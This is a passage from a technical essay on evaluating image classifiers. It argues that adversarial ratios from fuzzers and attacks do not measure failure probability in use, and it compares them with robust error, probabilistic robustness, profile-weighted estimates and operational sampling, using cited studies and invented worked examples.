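Yuan and colleagues also used the criteria to guide a fuzzer, and Kim and colleagues consider this part of the study well designed. The fuzzer started from 1,000 test images and ran for up to 10,000 rounds or six hours. In each round it tried up to 50 alterations and kept the first valid one that raised coverage. For comparison, a random fuzzer kept its alterations without checking validity or coverage. These are some of the results for ResNet50 on CIFAR10:

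| Criterion guiding the fuzzer | Images kept | Failures | Adversarial ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 10,000 | 4,730 | 47.3% |
| Neuron coverage | 1,817 | 1,063 | 58.5% |
| Outputs outside the training range | 10 | 8 | 80.0% |
| Surprise, based on distances | 889 | 743 | 83.6% |
| Neural Coverage | 10,000 | 8,716 | 87.2% |

The suite of ten images has a much higher adversarial ratio than the random one, but the random fuzzer found almost 600 times as many failures. Neither comparison is enough to choose between them, especially since some of the random images may have been invalid. Ten images are clearly too few to test a classifier with ten classes, but a reader who saw only "80%" would not know the suite was that small.

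Neural Coverage came first by both measures. Its images were also the most natural by the two automatic scores, and the classifier's wrong answers covered all ten classes. This is decent evidence that Neural Coverage guides this fuzzer well. Its score has no upper limit, which probably helped because the fuzzer could keep finding alterations that raised it, while the criterion based on the training range accepted only ten images.

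### Evidence about coverage and evidence about the ratio

The correlation studies are mostly evidence about coverage. Harel-Canada et al. and Chen et al. found that structural coverage is a poor guide to the share of failures. This counts against coverage only if we already assume that a suite with more failures is better. Otherwise, a low correlation shows only that the two measures differ, not which is the better guide to a suite's quality. The studies therefore don't justify trusting the adversarial ratio instead.

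Other evidence counts against using the adversarial ratio to judge a test suite. Deleting passing tests raises the ratio, an attack can bring it close to 100% while adding little coverage, and images with no adversarial inputs among them can still detect faults. The size of the suite can distort comparisons of both coverage and failure counts, and a correlation between the two doesn't show that either is a good measure of test quality.

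Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage criteria by how they respond to suites that detect different numbers of faults. These faults can be real or artificial, because the field still lacks a comprehensive collection of real ones. They also suggest building a series of suites, each containing all the tests of the one before, so that the order from weaker to stronger is clear.

Chen and colleagues' design could be adapted to test adversarial inputs. A tester could build many suites of 500 images, with shares of adversarial examples from 0% to 100%, and count the mutants that each suite kills. If the number rose steadily with the share, that would support using a high adversarial ratio. If it peaked at 30%, adding more adversarial examples beyond that share would make the suite worse.

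## Does the ratio predict how often the classifier fails in use?

A test suite can reveal many faults without showing how often users will run into them, because that depends on which images the classifier receives after release. A bank's machine that reads digits from flat, well-lit scans will rarely receive darkened digits like those DeepXplore makes, but a phone app that reads digits from photographs may receive them every evening.

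Software engineers use an operational profile to describe how likely different inputs are when the software is in use. A classifier's failure probability in use is the chance that it mislabels the next image drawn from that profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes assessment testing, which estimates this probability, from debug testing, which looks for as many failures as possible. Most tools that produce adversarial ratios do debug testing.

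### Two averages with different weights

Let $e(x)$ be 1 if the classifier mislabels image $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Let $u(x)$ be the probability of $x$ in use and $g(x)$ the share of the generated tests that are $x$. If the oracle is right and the base is the generated images, then

$$\text{failure probability in use} = \sum_x e(x)\,u(x), \qquad \text{adversarial ratio} = \sum_x e(x)\,g(x)$$

The first formula is the discrete form of the one in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021). The two averages are equal if the generator produces each image with the same probability that the image has in use. Otherwise, they are equal only if the mislabelled images happen to have the same total weight in both averages, as when the classifier labels every image correctly or every image incorrectly.

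A generator that searches for failures puts extra weight on images with $e(x) = 1$, so its ratio will usually be higher than the failure probability. But it can also be lower, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments, where TensorFuzz found no adversarial inputs although the networks surely made some mistakes on ordinary images.

An invented example shows that the ratio can even rank two models the wrong way round:

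| Kind of image | Share in use | Share of generated tests | Errors, model A | Errors, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scans | 97% | 10% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Dark scans | 2% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Unusual handwriting | 1% | 30% | 50% | 20% |

Model A has an adversarial ratio of 33%, and model B has a ratio of 12%. But A fails on 1.6% of images in use and B fails on 2.3%, because B is worse at classifying the clear scans that make up almost all of those images.

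The failure probability also differs between users of the same model. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, an older language model that scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. By a simple weighted average, the model would get 87.3% right for a user with nine tasks of the first kind for each one of the second, and 58.8% for a user with the opposite mix. In the study that the paper cites, changing only the assumed mix substantially changed the estimated reliability. The mixes were illustrative, and nobody has published a measured mix for most deployed systems.

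### Under 2% and 87.8%

Pei and colleagues tested three LeNets with accuracies between 98.33% and 98.96%. On average, these networks misread 1.37% of ordinary MNIST test digits, or about 8 in 550. Sekhon and Fleming report an adversarial ratio of 87.8% for the same three designs, but their inputs came from a search for failures, so the ratio does not measure how often the networks misread ordinary digits. The trained weights may also differ between the two studies.

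To get from 87.8% to a failure probability, we would need to know how often images like the generated ones occur in use. Suppose they make up a share $q$ of all images, the rest are like MNIST's test digits, and every corner case is an error. The failure probability would be

$$(1-q) \times 1.37\% + q \times 87.8\%$$

If one image in 10,000 is like the generated ones, the formula gives an error rate of 1.38%, which is practically the ordinary rate. With one in 100 it is 2.2%, and with one in ten it is 10%. We can't determine from the adversarial ratio which of these values of $q$ is realistic. The formula probably also overstates the effect, because a disagreement can mean that only one of the three networks is wrong.

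Ordinary test accuracy has a similar but usually much smaller weakness. Zhao and colleagues point out that it estimates reliability only if the test set represents the operational profile. Developers often collect balanced data, with similar numbers of images in each class, because they want the model to do well on every class or don't yet know how people will use it. If a classifier is bad at eights and a customer's forms are full of eights, its accuracy on a balanced set will overstate its accuracy on those forms.

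### Robust error and the proportion of bad neighbours

Two other measures are easy to confuse with the adversarial ratio. Both describe what happens around a correctly labelled image $x$ with label $y$.

The robust error is the share of images that the classifier already gets wrong or that have at least one adversarial example within a stated distance $\varepsilon$. An image with one adversarial example counts as much as an image with many.

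The second measure is the local proportion of misclassified points. It is the probability that a random change within the same distance leads to a wrong label:

$$q_\varepsilon(x) = P\big(f(x') \neq y\big), \qquad x' \text{ random within distance } \varepsilon \text{ of } x$$

Suppose the only permitted change is to darken any of 20 chosen pixels by a fixed amount. Each pixel can be darkened or left alone, so there are $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 versions of the image. Suppose also that the classifier mislabels only the version with all 20 pixels darkened. The image counts as 1 in the robust error but has a local proportion of about 0.000001. If every image in a test set were like this, the robust error would be 100%, but the classifier would mislabel a version picked at random only about once in a million tries.

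An attack success rate comes closer to measuring the robust error than the failure probability in use. If an attack stays within $\varepsilon$ and never changes the true label, every success proves that the image has an adversarial example. A failure doesn't prove that the image has none, since a better attack might have found one. The share of images on which the attack ends in a wrong label is therefore a lower bound on the robust error. The "empirical robustness" of Wang and colleagues is the model's accuracy on adversarial examples made by a named attack, so it is an upper bound on the share of images that are truly robust.

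In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of robustness for 229 trained models. These are some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, trained either in the standard way or on images from PGD attacks. AutoAttack is a particularly strong attack. The random changes are drawn uniformly, up to a maximum change per pixel.

| | Standard training | Training on PGD attacks |
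|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 94.85% | 83.83% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 0.0% | 46.34% |
| Still correct after random changes up to 0.03 | 97.64% | 99.63% |
| Still correct after random changes up to 0.12 | 47.07% | 94.85% |

The standard network has a robust error of 100% at the attack's distance. Yet only 2.36% of random changes of up to 0.03 to images it labels correctly produce an error.

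The last two rows leave out images that the network gets wrong without any change. If we count those as errors too, the standard network is right on about 92.6% of images with the smaller random changes (0.9485 × 0.9764), and the other network on 83.5%. With the larger changes, the standard network is right on 44.6% and the other on 79.5%. The standard network would therefore be the better choice for a user with clean or slightly noisy images, despite its robust error of 100%, but not for one with very noisy images.

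The error rate also varies between images, around the average of 2.36%. For 89.82% of the images that the standard network labels correctly, at least 99% of the small random changes leave the label correct. The other 10.18% of images account for most of the errors.

The local proportion also depends on the kind of noise. With Gaussian noise at the 0.12 setting, the standard network was still correct 30.6% of the time, compared with 47.07% for uniform noise. To predict failures in use, a tester needs to know what noise the camera produces.

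Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that real inputs come from non-adversarial distributions, so it is enough for a network to be robust with high probability. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) places this probabilistic robustness between average and worst-case performance, because it allows errors on a small share of the changes to an input. This is a sensible aim for ordinary use if the distribution used to calculate the probability resembles the distribution of inputs in use.

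### How to estimate a proportion of one in a billion

A tester can estimate a large local proportion by trying random changes and counting the errors. If only one change in a billion causes an error, this method takes billions of tries. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) solves this problem by splitting the rare event into a chain of more common ones.

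Their method starts with, say, 10,000 random versions of an image. For each version, it computes how close the classifier is to a wrong label, measured as the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. It keeps the worst tenth, copies them until there are 10,000 again, and moves each copy around at random without letting it fall below the level just reached. It repeats these steps until the classifier mislabels at least a tenth of the versions.

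Each full round multiplies the estimate by 0.1. If 40% of the versions are misclassified after six rounds, the local proportion is about $0.1^6 \times 0.4$, or four in ten million. This uses only seven sets of 10,000 starting points, but moving the copies takes many more runs of the network.

Webb and colleagues checked the splitting method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already identified the 172 of 500 stated properties that the network could violate. Simple sampling with ten billion tries missed 8 of the 172, while the splitting method found a violation of every one. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with simple sampling. The two methods also agreed on image classifiers where errors were common enough to compare.

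The local proportion covers only the surroundings of one image. To get the probability of failure in use, we have to weight each image's proportion by how often users' inputs fall in its surroundings.

### Weighting small regions by use

Zhao and colleagues do this by dividing the space of possible inputs into small cells. Each cell should be small enough that all the images in it have the same true label. The tester estimates the probability $u_i$ that an input in use falls into cell $i$, and the share $\lambda_i$ of inputs in that cell that the classifier mislabels. The failure probability is then

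$$\lambda = \sum_i u_i \lambda_i$$

To estimate $u_i$, they place a smooth bump of probability at each known data point and add up the bumps. To estimate $\lambda_i$, they sample points from the cell and compare the classifier's labels with the label of the known data there. If a cell contains no data, they use the label that the classifier gives most often in that cell, which assumes that the classifier is mostly right. If a cell contains data with different labels, they assume the worst and set $\lambda_i$ to 1.

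Their first example has inputs of only two numbers, which gives 250 × 250 cells. An image with 784 pixels would have far too many cells to visit, so for images they used an autoencoder to compress each picture into 8 numbers for MNIST or 16 for CIFAR10, divided that smaller space into cells, and tested only the most probable ones.

| Data | Error on the test set | Plain average over cells | Average weighted by use |
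|---|---|---|---|
| Two-number example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

The plain average counts every tested cell equally, however rarely its images occur, so it is the closest of the three to an adversarial ratio. For MNIST, weighting by use lowers the average by about two thirds, presumably because the cells with many errors are mostly rare ones. In the two-number example, weighting raises it, since the errors lie near the middle of the space, where inputs are most common. For CIFAR10, weighting makes almost no difference. So we can't correct unweighted figures by reducing them all by the same factor.

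These results show how much the weights can matter, but I would not treat 3.65% as the MNIST network's real failure probability.

The profile came from the datasets, not from records of people using a digit reader. The image experiments have no confidence bounds, and the calculation assumes that inputs are spread evenly within each cell. The calculation is also slow. At 0.43 seconds per cell, the 170,000 MNIST cells would take about 20 hours if run one after another. The 23,000 CIFAR10 cells would take about 43 hours.

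The profile can also guide the search for failures. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) warn that a search that ignores the profile may waste effort on images that are unrealistic or very rare. They propose looking for "operational" adversarial examples, which have a relatively high chance of occurring in use. A count of these would be more informative about reliability than an ordinary count, but it would still have to be weighted to give a probability.

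### Sampling the images that users send

If the classifier is already running, or the tester has a good collection of images from its intended setting, it is simpler to estimate the failure probability directly from the share of errors in a random, hand-labelled sample of these images.

*Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) points out that this takes a lot of work when the classifier is very accurate, because people spend most of their time labelling images that it got right. Even if the classifier makes no errors, the tester needs about 3,000 labelled images to claim with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 0.1%.

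*Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) and *DeepSample* (2024) therefore choose suspicious images more often and correct for this afterwards. Suppose users have sent 10,000 images, and the classifier was unsure about 1,000 of them. The tester has people label 100 images from each group:

| Group | Images in use | Images labelled | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier unsure | 1,000 | 100 | 30 |
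| Classifier confident | 9,000 | 100 | 1 |

The tester found 31 errors in 200 images, a ratio of 15.5%. But only a tenth of the images in use belong to the unsure group, where the error rate was 30%, and the rest belong to the confident group, where it was 1%. The estimated failure probability in use is therefore 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1% = 3.9%. The same tests produced both a useful collection of failures and an estimate of reliability. The estimate is rough because almost a quarter of it comes from a single error in the confident group.

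*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) describes a sampling method that uses the network's internal representation of the images. It needed only about half as many labels as simple random sampling for the same precision. The experiments used LeNet, VGG and ResNet networks, so the saving may differ for current models.

The same correction does not work for most adversarial ratios. In the example, the tester knows how likely each image was to enter the sample. A gradient search follows one path from each seed and has practically no chance of reaching most of the images that users will send. Weighting cannot account for errors on images that the generator could never produce.

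The correction also assumes that the profile stays the same. *Operation is the hardest teacher* warns that neural networks are more likely than traditional software to fail unexpectedly when conditions drift from those before release. A new camera or a new group of customers can make an earlier estimate wrong even if the classifier hasn't changed.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) combines observations from use with earlier evidence to assess a two-class classifier. It treats the probabilities of a false positive and a false negative separately, and their sum is the probability of failure per classification. The assessor first states a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the accuracy exceeds 0.999. Many probability distributions fit that statement, so the method uses the one that, after the observations, least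 supports the reliability claim. The assessor doesn't have to invent a precise prior belief, but still has to justify the 90%. An adversarial ratio alone can't justify that figure, because it doesn't measure how often the failing images occur.

### When an attacker chooses the images

Someone who tests a classifier for security can object that average use is the wrong measure, because an attacker doesn't draw images from the operational profile. If one altered image in a billion gets past a filter for banned pictures, the attacker will look for that image and upload it, however unlikely it is to appear in ordinary use.

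This objection is correct, and Webb and colleagues accept it. They write that against an effective adversary, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. Their method may also miss a counterexample that occupies too small a part of the space. The 100% robust error in the *PRBench* results is a serious security concern, however well the same network handles random noise.

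Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, compare the two purposes to functional testing, which checks whether software does its normal job, and penetration testing, which checks whether someone can break in. They write that it is unknown whether adversarial robustness correlates with performance in a non-adversarial environment, so testers should examine the two separately.

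A system can receive both ordinary and adversarial images. Suppose 1% of the images sent to the standard ResNet-18 come from attackers who always succeed, and the rest are ordinary. Its overall failure probability is 0.99 × 5.15% + 1% = 6.1%, less than one percentage point above its ordinary error rate. That increase could still be unacceptable if each successful attack opens a locked door, in which case the tester has to weight failures by harm as well as frequency.

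Testing with a weak attack can greatly underestimate the robust error. Zhang and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 trained on random changes, with extra weight on the changes that caused the largest errors. It labelled 41.79% of the images correctly under a 10-step PGD attack and 33.45% under a 20-step one, but none under a CW attack. A tester who ran only the 10-step PGD attack would report errors on about 58% of the images, although the robust error was 100%.
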